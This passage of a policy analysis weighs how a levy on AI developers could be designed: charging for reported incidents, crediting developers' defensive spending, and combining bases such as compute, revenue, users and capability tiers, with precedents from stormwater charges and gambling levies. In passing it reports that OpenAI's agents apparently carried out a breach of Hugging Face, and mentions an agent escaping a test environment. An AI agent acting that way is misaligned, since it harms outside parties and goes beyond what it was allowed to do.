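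Confidentiality would be another obstacle. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and will anonymise its annual summary, so a developer could not check whether the authority had counted its competitors' incidents fairly. States also may not see one another's reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already have. A state that charged developers for incidents would need something like this to see their full records.

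### Making it pay to report

Experience rating would have made Anthropic's review expensive. With a standard charge of $100 million, each incident adds $20 million in the first year, so finding three would have cost Anthropic $60 million that it could have avoided by not looking. Each incident also stays in the average and keeps raising the charge in later years, though by less as more years of data come in. One first-year incident adds about $75 million over five years.

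If the authority caught one concealment in four, it would need a penalty of $225 million on top of the unpaid $75 million to deter concealment. New York's penalties for failing to report are tiny by comparison. Counting self-reported incidents at half would reduce the necessary penalty to $75 million. This discount would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, but the authority can't create much of that incentive if it never learns about them.

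The discount should depend on how quickly a developer reports an incident. New York's 72-hour limit runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough information to reasonably believe one has, which rewards a developer for not investigating. A levy would do better to count from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. An investigator could then argue that OpenAI's time should count from the alert of 27 June, more than three weeks before it realised what its agents had done.

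Aviation in the United States keeps incident reporting separate from punishment. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

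An AI authority could similarly require developers to report a wide range of events and charge for only a few. Arnold and Llerena make a related argument that categories should be broad where reporting is simple and narrow where the obligations are heavier. They also warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported the message board in May as a near miss without being charged. If it then did nothing, the charge for the July breach should have been higher.

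The UK government is considering how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the duty to report might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services. Victims' reports would still be of some use to a levy authority, because victims can notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI. But victims can rarely tell which model attacked them, so their reports would need to be matched with developers' logs.

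That would require an investigator with access to those logs. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood, examine the Hugging Face breach, but it set the terms and limited them to a period of a few weeks at most, ending on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the period began on 7 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June, and either date excludes the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. An authority would most need those answers before changing a developer's contribution. The authority should appoint the investigators itself and charge the developer for their time, whatever they find, so that neither side gains from a short inquiry.

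### What a clean record shows

Experience rating works best for harms that are frequent and fairly small, and it hardly works for rare catastrophes. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while the other half are careless and have a 1 in 100 chance. A careless developer would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without causing one. After ten clean years, the probability that a developer is careful would have risen only from 50% to about 52%.

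The credibility formula leads to the same conclusion. With these figures, K is about 204, so a ten-year record would have a weight of less than 5%. A developer's own record would take about 204 years to count for half of its rating, even if the developer trained the same model throughout.

Smaller incidents can help predict a catastrophe if they share a cause with it. An agent's escape from a test environment may well be a warning about worse escapes, but it is little evidence of whether the developer's chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job when it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Its record concerned slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a well will blow out.

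## Should a developer's own defensive spending reduce its levy?

A levy could also include an offset credit, which reduces the amount a developer owes to reflect its own defensive spending. With a 50% credit, a developer that spent $10 million fixing other people's software would owe $5 million less.

The case for credits is that developers have things a public fund can't easily buy. They employ people who know how their models attack software, they can use models that nobody else has yet, and they are often the first to learn of a new danger. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to limit the damage after the PHP flaws became public. A contractor hired with OpenAI's money would probably have started later and known less.

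The fund could instead collect the whole levy and pay developers for specific jobs it chooses. Under a credit, developers choose the work, and may prefer a project that shows off their newest model to replacing a hospital's old servers. But a credit is faster, because developers don't have to wait for a tender before fixing a flaw that attackers are also looking for.

### Which spending should count?

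Safeguards on a developer's own model lower the defensive burden, but they should reduce the developer's levy rate, as in the scorecard for risk-rated premiums, rather than earn a credit. Because a credit is based on spending, a developer that spent $50 million on a poor filter would get ten times as much as one that spent $5 million on a good filter. If the rate were based on test results, the developer with the good filter would get the lower rate. Using both a credit and a reduced rate would reward the same safeguard twice.

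A developer's spending to protect its own property, such as its offices and payroll system, should not reduce its levy, because the developer already has good reason to protect them. The scorecard already covers the security of model weights.

That leaves help for outsiders, such as patching shared software, warning hospitals about a flaw or giving them tools to find it. The developer pays for this work but other people get most of the benefit, so it will probably do too little of it without a reward. Repairing PHP may also protect the developer's own website, but if the developer publishes the fix, it seems reasonable to count the whole cost.

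### How Philadelphia credits drainage

The closest precedent is the stormwater charge in many American cities. Rain runs off roofs and car parks into the sewers, and cities charge for hard surface as a proxy because measuring each property's runoff would be expensive. Philadelphia used to charge by the size of a property's water meter, so a car park with no water supply paid nothing. Since July 2010 it has charged by area. Businesses pay for both their total area and their hard surface, under rules set out in the Philadelphia Water Department's *Stormwater Management Service Charge Credits and Appeals Manual* (2023).

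Owners can reduce the bill by building something that manages the first 1.5 inches of runoff, such as a basin that holds rainwater and releases it slowly. For a property that drains into the city's sewers, the formula is:

billable hard surface = hard surface − 0.8 × hard surface that drains into approved structures

A warehouse with 100,000 square feet of hard surface, 60,000 of which drain into a basin, therefore gets a credit for 48,000 square feet and pays for the other 52,000. The city also subtracts the 48,000 from the warehouse's total area. The credit for such a property is capped at 80%, or 87% if it also has an industrial stormwater permit. Every owner still owes a minimum monthly charge.

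The credit lasts four years. To renew it, the owner pays $280 and sends recent photographs, maintenance records and a note of any changes to the property. The city can inspect on 48 hours' written notice after an application, and it can end the credit at any time if the basin is badly maintained or doesn't work. A credit against an AI levy would need to expire much sooner, because developers replace their models so often.

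Philadelphia gives credit for the area drained, not the money spent, so an owner who builds a basin cheaply gets the same credit as one who overpays. It also gives credit for drainage that its building rules already required, for existing trees that overhang hard ground and for basins that owners built with city grants. Much of this is not additional spending, meaning spending that happens only because a credit or rule rewards it. The policy still makes sense, because a property that sends less water into the sewers costs less to serve, whatever the owner's reasons.

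The scheme is therefore a better template for adjusting a developer's rate than for crediting its help to others. A developer should pay a lower rate for a safer model, whatever made it safer. But when a developer deducts the cost of patching PHP, the fund loses money it could have spent on defence, so it matters whether the developer would have done the patching anyway.

The UNC School of Government's *Encouraging Property Improvements with Stormwater Fee Credit Programs* finds that very few stormwater credit programmes have reported significant take-up. One city programme in North Carolina collected fees from thousands of properties and gave credits to two. This is partly because many programmes credit existing buildings only for work that goes beyond current regulations, which weakens the incentive to bring an old building up to standard. AI developers would have much larger bills and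 accountants to reduce them, so an AI authority would be more likely to receive too many claims than too few.

Attaching strict conditions to a credit may help. UConn NEMO, a University of Connecticut programme on land use and water, cites a 2014 study of credits for American homeowners. The study found that where utilities set minimum treatment requirements, the reduction in runoff was worth more than the credit.

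### What Chinese firms called research

Tax breaks for research show what can go wrong when a government rewards a category of spending. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that cut a firm's income tax rate to 15% if it spent a large enough share of its sales on research. From 2008 the standard rate was 25%, and the required share was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones.

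This created a notch. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million could raise its research spending from 2.9% to 3% of sales for 1 million yuan and save about 10 million in tax.

Chen and colleagues used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered at the threshold for their own size group, not at the other two groups' thresholds. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, did not cluster until the reform abolished those rates. In 2011 the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large firms near the threshold, 17% among medium firms and 10% among small ones.

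Some of that increase came from relabelling other costs as research. Chinese accounts record research under administrative expenses, along with office equipment, travel and managers' salaries, so firms can easily relabel those costs. At the threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues modelled how firms choose between doing research and relabelling other costs, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

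Relabelling is the most natural explanation for at least part of the increase, because the clustering and the drop in other expenses occur at the same thresholds. The drop does not prove relabelling by itself, since firms chose whether to join the programme and might have moved money into real research or found research costs they had previously overlooked.

Applicants had to pass a special audit, and sales-tax invoices made it hard to invent expenses. Neither stopped firms from relabelling other spending as research, because an invoice can show that a firm bought a computer but not that a researcher used it. The problem would be worse at an AI developer, where the same engineers may look for flaws in a hospital's software and then use what they learn to improve a commercial product.

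Chen and colleagues also compared the programme with an ordinary tax credit, which pays the same percentage on all research spending. The ordinary credit worked better when firms had little incentive to relabel, but the notch could work better when relabelling was common, because it left the government fewer claims to check. An AI authority would have only five or ten claimants, so it could examine every claim closely without a notch.

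### Train or pay

A train-or-pay levy gives employers a similar choice between training their staff and paying the government. Australia's Training Guarantee, introduced in 1990, required employers with payrolls above A$200,000 to spend at least 1% of payroll on training or pay the shortfall to the tax office. The minimum was later raised to 1.5%.

Surveys by the Australian Bureau of Statistics put employers' average spending on formal training at 2.2% of pay in 1989 and 2.9% in 1993. The government suspended the scheme in 1994, and by 1996 the average had fallen to 2.5%. The scheme may have increased training, but employers also had a reason to keep better records while it was in force, and the economy went into recession and recovered over the same years.

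Average spending was already 2.2% before the scheme began, more than twice the first legal minimum, so many large employers probably had to change only their paperwork. A credit that starts with a developer's first dollar of defensive spending would have the same weakness, because it would reward spending the developer was already doing.

### A credit that loses money

Suppose a developer owes a $100 million levy, and the law gives a 50% credit for defensive spending, capped at 40% of the levy. The developer reports $80 million of defensive spending and gets the maximum credit of $40 million. Of that spending, $20 million is ordinary product work relabeled as defensive, $30 million is real defensive work that the developer would have done anyway, and only the remaining $30 million is defensive work added because of the credit.

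The fund loses $40 million and society gains $30 million of new defence, so there is $10 million less defensive spending than if the developer had paid the levy in full. The developer is $10 million better off. The result depends on how much of the claim the authority accepts:

| Spending accepted | Credit | New defence | Net change in defensive spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $80m | $40m | $30m | −$10m |
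| $60m, without the relabelled costs | $30m | $30m | $0 |
| $30m, additional spending only | $15m | $30m | +$15m |

Below the cap, a credit increases total defensive spending only if the share of claimed spending that is additional exceeds the credit rate. Here that share is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%, and the rate is 50%, so the credit does not increase total defensive spending.

The first row could still be a good bargain if developers are better at the work than anyone the fund could hire. The developer's $30 million would have to achieve as much as $40 million of the fund's spending, so each dollar would have to buy a third more defence. That is plausible for using an unreleased model to find flaws in shared software, but much less so for installing patches in hospitals.

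The cap limits the fund's loss, but claims for relabelled or existing spending can use it up. The $50 million of such spending earns $25 million in credit, which leaves only $15 million to encourage new work. If the authority rejected those claims, the developer could earn credit on up to $80 million of additional spending under the same cap.

Under a cost-sharing levy, the developer's competitors would have to make up the missing $40 million.

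### Checking the claim

An audit of cost categories could remove some of the $20 million of relabelled work, especially if the auditor looked for other budgets that shrank as the defensive budget grew, as Chen and colleagues did. It would not remove the $30 million of existing work, because that work is genuine and correctly labelled.

Approval in advance deals with that problem better, because the authority can refuse a project that the developer has already announced or budgeted for. Philadelphia requires it for one type of credit, where a drainage structure also serves open land. But a developer could delay announcing a project until it had applied, and some work can't wait for approval. The authority could approve standing programmes once a year and let developers claim for emergency work afterwards.

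It could also subtract what each developer spent before the levy began. That would remove the $30 million in the example, but it would give the least credit to the developer that had already been spending the most. The reference years should at least be earlier than the first draft of the law, so that developers don't cut their defensive spending while legislators debate it.

Paying for measured results avoids arguments about cost. The authority could pay a fixed credit for each serious flaw that a developer finds and fixes in widely used software. It should not pay for reports alone, because that would leave volunteers with even more reports to sort. Paying for fixes could still favour easy repairs over important ones. The results of early warnings are also hard to measure, because a good warning may prevent an attack without anyone knowing.

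The people who receive the help could also confirm that they used it. Software maintainers and hospital security teams can recognise a useless contribution much faster than an accountant. However, they have little reason to refuse a gift or offend a donor. The authority could give each of them a limited number of endorsements to divide among developers, so that endorsing a poor contribution would leave fewer endorsements for good ones.

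A sensible approach for most projects would be to require approval in advance and confirmation from the recipient afterward, and to set the cost by audit. The credit could depend on results where these are easy to define, as with a published fix.

### What is free access worth?

Much of what developers offer defenders is use of their own models rather than money. In 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Claude Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation received $2.5 million of the donations for two of its security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million.

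The $4 million is easy to value, but the $100 million in credits is not. Suppose Anthropic owed the levy in the example and defenders used all the credits. Counted at face value, the credits would earn the maximum reduction of $40 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If the same ratio applied to Mythos Preview, the $100 million of use would cost about $15 million to supply, and Anthropic would gain $25 million by giving it away.

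The credits would cost Anthropic more to provide if it had no spare chips and had to turn away paying customers. An auditor could check whether this happened and, if not, count only the cost of supplying the credits. Face value is a bad measure because a developer sets its own prices and could raise them before donating. The authority should also count only the credits that defenders use, since the donation was promised and reported as "up to" a given amount.

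The cost of supplying access doesn't measure its value to a defender. One way to estimate that value would be to offer some recipients a choice between credits and cash. If a hospital would rather have $30 in cash than $100 in credits, the credits are worth less than $30 to it. For a model that isn't on general sale, the value could be far above the cost of supply, because recipients couldn't otherwise buy early access at any price.

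The case for a credit also depends on who receives the access. Project Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Anthropic, which also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They can use the model on their own systems and on open-source software. When Microsoft secures a product that hospitals use, outsiders benefit, but Microsoft could have paid for the work itself. A credit is easiest to justify for access given to volunteers, hospitals and others who could not have afforded it.

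Recipients of a developer's defensive spending can have a conflict of interest when judging it. The Linux Foundation, for example, is a launch partner in Project Glasswing and received part of the donated money, so its approval alone should not decide how much credit Anthropic gets.

The British government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nation.Cymru reported that the lab would have up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government. The companies will contribute in kind rather than in cash, according to the official announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide model credits, access and technical support worth up to £100 million.

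The laboratory can spend the credits on the two companies' models, as WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) explains. It can't use them to pay its scientists or run a vaccine trial. If both companies had Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue, £200 million of model use would cost them about £30 million to provide. The technical support is easier to value, because an auditor can multiply the engineers' hours by their hourly pay.

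Some of the contribution is also marketing. OpenAI will provide its share through the programme described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences research model, and helps selected developers launch biodefence tools. A laboratory that builds its detection system around one company's model may have to start paying for it when the free credits run out. The authority could assign a lower value to a gift that ties the recipient to one supplier, or require the developer to keep supplying the model at a fixed price for several years.

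Both companies made these offers when there was no levy to offset. If Parliament introduced a levy now and credited the £200 million against it, the credit would reduce revenue without adding to the defence the companies have already promised.

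## How do the bases compare on the same developers, and can they be combined?

The examples so far used different companies and budgets, so the bases are hard to rank. For a direct comparison, suppose five invented developers must together raise $1 billion a year under a cost-sharing levy, with no credits for their own defensive spending. Alder runs a popular consumer assistant. Birch sells to businesses and has the model most capable of cyberattacks. Cedar releases open weights and earns very little. Dogwood has built a modest model into a search engine with a huge audience. Elm makes models for weather forecasting and materials science.

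| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 40% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Revenue | 50% | 40% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Users | 50% | 2.5% | 1% | 45% | 1.5% |
| Tier points | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Capability-driven burden | 35% | 40% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Reach-driven burden | 45% | 10% | 5% | 38% | 2% |

The authority awards tier points for dangerous capabilities. Birch has 8 of the 17 points, so under a levy on tier points it would owe 8/17 of the fund, or about $471 million. The last two rows show what each developer would owe if the authority knew the true burden. The first of these rows covers costs that depend on a model's most dangerous ability, and the second covers costs that grow with the model's use.

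The misallocation is the amount of money that falls on the wrong developer:

misallocation = ½ × Σ |charge − burden|

The misallocation is half the sum of all five developers' overpayments and underpayments. The sum is halved because every dollar that one developer overpays is a dollar that another underpays. For example, if the fund pays for capability-driven costs and the base is compute, Alder overpays by $50 million, Dogwood by $110 million and Elm by $40 million, while Birch and Cedar each underpay by $100 million. These amounts add up to $400 million, so the misallocation is $200 million.

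| Base | Fund pays for capability-driven costs | Fund pays for reach-driven costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $200m | $280m |
| Revenue | $190m | $350m |
| Users | $565m | $120m |
| Tier points | $125m | $556m |
| Half tiers, half revenue | $82m | $408m |
| Half tiers, half users | $232m | $220m |
| Equal shares | $350m | $430m |

The four single bases rank in opposite orders for capability-driven and reach-driven costs. Tier points are the best base for capability-driven costs and the worst for reach-driven costs, and the reverse is true of users. Where either ranks last, it does worse than a flat charge of $200 million per developer, which requires no measurement. Compute and revenue do better than the flat charge for both kinds of cost but are never the best base.

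Mixing tiers with revenue works well for capability-driven costs because some of the errors offset each other. Tiers undercharge Alder by $115 million and revenue overcharges it by $150 million, so the mixture overcharges it by only $18 million.

These shares are all assumed, not estimated from real companies, and some of the results depend heavily on them. If Cedar caused 5% of the capability-driven burden instead of 20%, and Birch caused the rest, revenue would do slightly better than tiers, at $190 million against $204 million. The contrast between tiers and users depends less on the exact shares, because it will appear whenever the most dangerous model has few users and the most popular one is fairly harmless.

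The measure also counts every misplaced dollar equally, regardless of the developer's revenue. If the five developers together earn $100 billion, a compute levy takes 5% of Elm's revenue and 0.8% of Alder's, although Alder overpays by more dollars.

### Two accounts

An authority that pays for both kinds of cost could keep two accounts, each with its own base. Here is the result if it spends $500 million on each kind, charging for the first by tier points and for the second by users:

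| | Capability account | Reach account | Total charge | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $118m | $250m | $368m | $400m |
| Birch | $235m | $12.5m | $248m | $250m |
| Cedar | $118m | $5m | $123m | $125m |
| Dogwood | $29m | $225m | $254m | $210m |
| Elm | $0 | $7.5m | $7.5m | $15m |

Combining bases misallocates $44 million of the mixed burden, compared with $85 million for compute alone, $250 million for revenue, $331 million for tiers and $340 million for users.

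The "half tiers, half users" mixture produces the same charges. It looked mediocre in the earlier table because the fund was paying for only one kind of cost. Separate accounts have the advantage that the weights change with the budget. If the government spends more on detecting pathogens, the capability account grows and Birch's bill rises. The UK's planned spending would fall almost entirely in the capability account.

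Developers would then argue about which account should fund each item. Filtering hostile traffic, for example, belongs partly to both. If Dogwood persuaded the authority to move $100 million of spending from the reach account to the capability account, its own bill would fall by $39 million and Birch's would rise by $45 million. The authority should therefore publish its reasons for classifying each item and allow items to be split between the accounts.

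Two accounts don't always give the smallest misallocation, even in this example. If the authority spent $700 million on capability-driven costs and $300 million on reach-driven ones, the misallocation would be $74 million with two accounts and $65 million with compute alone. Compute does well here because developers' shares of compute happen to be close to their shares of that mix of costs. If Cedar switched to distillation and halved its compute, the misallocation under the compute levy would rise to $102 million, although nobody's burden had changed.

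### Three ways to combine bases

Two accounts amount to a weighted sum, which adds a developer's shares of several bases after multiplying each by a weight. An authority could instead multiply the bases together, or use one as a gate that decides who pays and another to set the amount. These rules give developers very different incentives to manipulate their numbers. The table shows what Alder would save by getting its tier points down from 4 to 2 without making its model any safer:

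| Rule | Alder's bill with 4 points | With 2 points | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half tiers, half users | $368m | $317m | $51m |
| Tiers multiplied by users | $743m | $592m | $152m |
| Only developers with 4 or more points pay, by users | $935m | $0 | $935m |

Alder would save $102 million under a levy on tier points alone, but half that under a weighted sum that gives tiers half the weight. The sum also gives Alder a reason to shrink its user count, so the authority has to guard both tier points and user counts against manipulation.

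If the levy multiplies the two bases, a small value for either can nearly eliminate a developer's bill. Birch has the most dangerous model but few users, so it would owe just $74 million. The misallocation would be $521 million for capability-driven costs and $293 million for reach-driven ones. Multiplication makes sense when one base scales the other, for instance if a more persuasive chatbot lets each scammer cheat more people, but not for capability-driven costs such as emergency patching.

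A gate concentrates the whole reward at one point, like the tax notches that soft drinks companies avoided by cutting sugar. If Alder fell below the gate, Birch's bill would rise from $47 million to $714 million. But a gate also saves work, because the authority need not count the users of Elm's models once tests show that the models have no dangerous capabilities. New York's assessment already has two gates, training compute and revenue.

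### New Zealand's weighted sum

New Zealand has combined bases in this way for gambling. New Zealand Parliament's *Gambling Act 2003* (2003) contains a formula for dividing the cost of preventing and treating gambling harm among sectors of the industry. One base is a sector's share of players' losses. The other is its share of the people who seek help from gambling services. The New Zealand Ministry of Health and Department of Internal Affairs' *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement Problem Gambling Levy 2025/26 to 2027/28* gives the shares, from which the last two columns follow:

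| | Share of losses | Share of people seeking help | Share of bill, weights 30/70 | Share of bill, weights 5/95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming machines outside casinos | 37.1% | 54.3% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Casinos | 21.2% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 20.4% |
| Race and sports betting | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
| Lotteries | 28.4% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 15.7% |

The Ministry preferred 30/70 because help-seeking mostly reflects severe problems, and nearly half of gambling harm comes from people at low risk. The New Zealand Gambling Commission's *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025) recommended 35/65. The number of people seeking help had fallen from 6,525 in 2013/14 to 3,897 in 2023, although players were losing more money and the rate of problem gambling had hardly changed. An industry group also questioned the quality of the help-seeking data.

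The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Strategy to Prevent and Minimise Gambling Harm 2025/26 to 2027/28* (2025) records that ministers kept the 30/70 weights. The Commission's weights would have saved gaming machine operators about NZ$0.7 million of the final three-year budget of NZ$81.4 million, before adjustments for earlier over- and underpayments. The sums would be much larger in AI. In the five-developer example, moving five percentage points of weight from tiers to users would cost Dogwood about $20 million a year.

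New Zealand's scheme has another weakness that an AI levy could share. Offshore online casinos paid nothing when the ministers set the rates, although some of their customers used the services the levy funded. Foreign open-weight developers could escape an AI levy in the same way.

The sectors are also broad. According to New Zealand Inland Revenue's *Problem gambling levy*, operators of gaming machines outside casinos pay 1.24% of their gaming profits, the highest of the four rates. Clubs New Zealand complains in *Government releases new Gambling Harm Strategy* that members' clubs pay the same rate as pubs despite running their machines more responsibly. Even if that is true, a separate rate would give pubs a reason to register as clubs.

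### Britain's rates by activity

Britain multiplies instead. Since April 2025, gambling operators have paid a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings, and the percentage depends on the activity. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates, including these:

| Activity | Rate | Levy on a yield of £100m |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 1.1% | £1.1m |
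| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £500,000 |
| Bingo halls | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Family entertainment centres | 0.1% | £100,000 |

The levy rates reflect harm only loosely. The UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) explains that problem gambling is more common with some online products, but also that premises are expensive to run. It rules out a pure "polluter pays" approach because the causes of harmful gambling are too complex. The government also lacked the evidence to estimate what gambling harm costs society, so it chose a target of £90 million to £100 million by looking at similar health services. Because the government fixed the rates and not the total, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year.

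An AI levy modelled on this one might multiply revenue by tier points and scale the bills to raise $1 billion. Birch would owe about $600 million. Cedar would owe $7.5 million despite its high rate, because it has almost no revenue. The misallocation would be $227 million for capability-driven costs and $502 million for reach-driven ones. Setting rates by activity works better in gambling, because an operator usually earns money from the people it harms.

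The consultation offers a practical lesson about defining classes of payer. The government had proposed a separate class for the four largest operators, which already gave the most voluntarily, but dropped the idea because a merger or sale could make the definition obsolete. A law that named the top five AI developers would have the same problem.

Operators also objected to paying twice when they needed several licences for one business. The government responded by charging machine licences only 0.1%. Double charging could also occur under the Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, which proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators. If an AI company earned $100 from a customer and spent $60 of it on rented computing, the two companies would together owe $4. A group that owned its data centres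 would owe $2.50 if the levy ignored internal transfers, so the levy would favour the largest groups.

Britain avoids one such overlap in its gambling duties. From April 2027 the duty on most online bets will be 25%, but the government will keep it at 15% for bets on British horse racing, because bookmakers already pay a separate 10% levy on those bets.

### Small firms and low-risk firms

Cedar and Elm have the same revenue, but Cedar causes 20 times as much of the capability-driven burden. An exemption for companies with low revenue would exempt both, and Cedar's competitors would have to pay its $200 million. Exemptions by size are easiest to defend when a bill would cost more to collect than it raised. The UK government first proposed exempting gambling licensees with a yield below £500,000, then found that this would exempt about 80% of them, and that thresholds of £250,000 and £100,000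 would exempt about as many. The government decided to exempt only licensees who owe £10 or less.

Charging only for the amount above a threshold removes the jump. Britain's horse-racing levy takes 10% of bookmakers' profits on the relevant bets and exempts the first £500,000. A bookmaker with £510,000 of these profits therefore owes £1,000, rather than the £51,000 it would owe under an all-or-nothing threshold. However, every separate company gets its own allowance, which creates a loophole. If each AI developer could exclude its first $1 billion of revenue, Dogwood would owe $74 million of the $1 billion fund on its revenue of $8 billion, but nothing if it split into eight equal companies.

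Grouping affiliates, so that companies under common control share one allowance, closes that loophole but opens a narrower one, because the law has to define control. A developer could keep only 49% of a company that trains its riskiest models. Counting large minority stakes and exclusive contracts would catch some of these arrangements, but it could also cover an ordinary investor, or a harmless firm like Elm that happened to have a large shareholder.

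Bands are simpler still. Britain's economic crime levy charges banks, accountants and other businesses subject to money-laundering rules a flat sum that depends on their UK revenue. The UK government's *Economic Crime Levy* gives the bands from April 2026:

| UK revenue | Charge | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| £10.2m or less | £0 | 0% |
| Over £10.2m, up to £36m | £10,200 | 0.03% to 0.1% |
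| Over £36m, up to £500m | £36,000 | 0.007% to 0.1% |
| Over £500m, up to £1bn | £500,000 | 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Over £1bn | £1m | Below 0.1% |

The government wants no business to pay more than 0.1% of its revenue, and sets each charge at 0.1% of the revenue at the bottom of its band. A company only has to know which band it is in, so small errors in its accounts rarely matter. But a company whose revenue rises from £499 million to £501 million owes an extra £464,000, and one with £20 billion pays the same £1 million as one with £1.1 billion. The government can raise more from the largest companies by changing one number, and has done so repeatedly. The top charge was £250,000 when the levy began in 2022 and £500,000 from April 2024, according to HMRC's *Economic Crime Levy*.

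Marginal relief would soften the jump by phasing in the higher charge. If a company paid £36,000 plus 10p for every pound of revenue above £500 million, up to the full £500,000, one with revenue of £501 million would owe £136,000. Companies with revenue between £500 million and about £504.6 million would pay less than they do now. The 10p rate is steep enough to give them some reason to hold back sales, but growing by £1 would no longer cost them £464,000.

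A cap limits a bill that a developer can't afford. Under a levy on tier points, Cedar would owe $235 million on revenue of $1 billion. A cap at 5% of revenue would reduce that to $50 million. If the other developers covered the rest in proportion to their points, the misallocation for capability-driven costs would rise from $125 million to $218 million, and Birch alone would pay $114 million more. It would be fairer to let taxpayers cover the shortfall, or to record it as a debt that Cedar repays once it earns more. Either way, a developer could lower its capped bill by letting a friendly company collect the revenue from its models.

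A further problem with a cap based on profit is that profit depends on whose rules the company uses to calculate it. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 2.4% for Microsoft, against a standard rate of 21%, so both have found ways to pay little tax relative to their profits. A legislature that wanted such a cap should use the profit in published accounts, not tax returns.

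Research exemptions are meant for developers like Elm, which would pay $50 million under a compute levy while causing only $10 million of capability-driven costs. But Cedar could claim one too, since it gives its models away and publishes papers about them. The authority could exclude both Cedar and dangerous biology models by granting the exemption only to models that score no tier points, and withdrawing it if a later version scores any.

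A very low rate is an alternative to a full exemption. British charity lotteries asked to pay nothing, but the law requires every licensed operator to contribute, so the government put them on the lowest rate, 0.1%. A token charge would keep Elm registered and reporting, which would help the authority notice if one of Elm's materials models turned out to be good at designing explosives.
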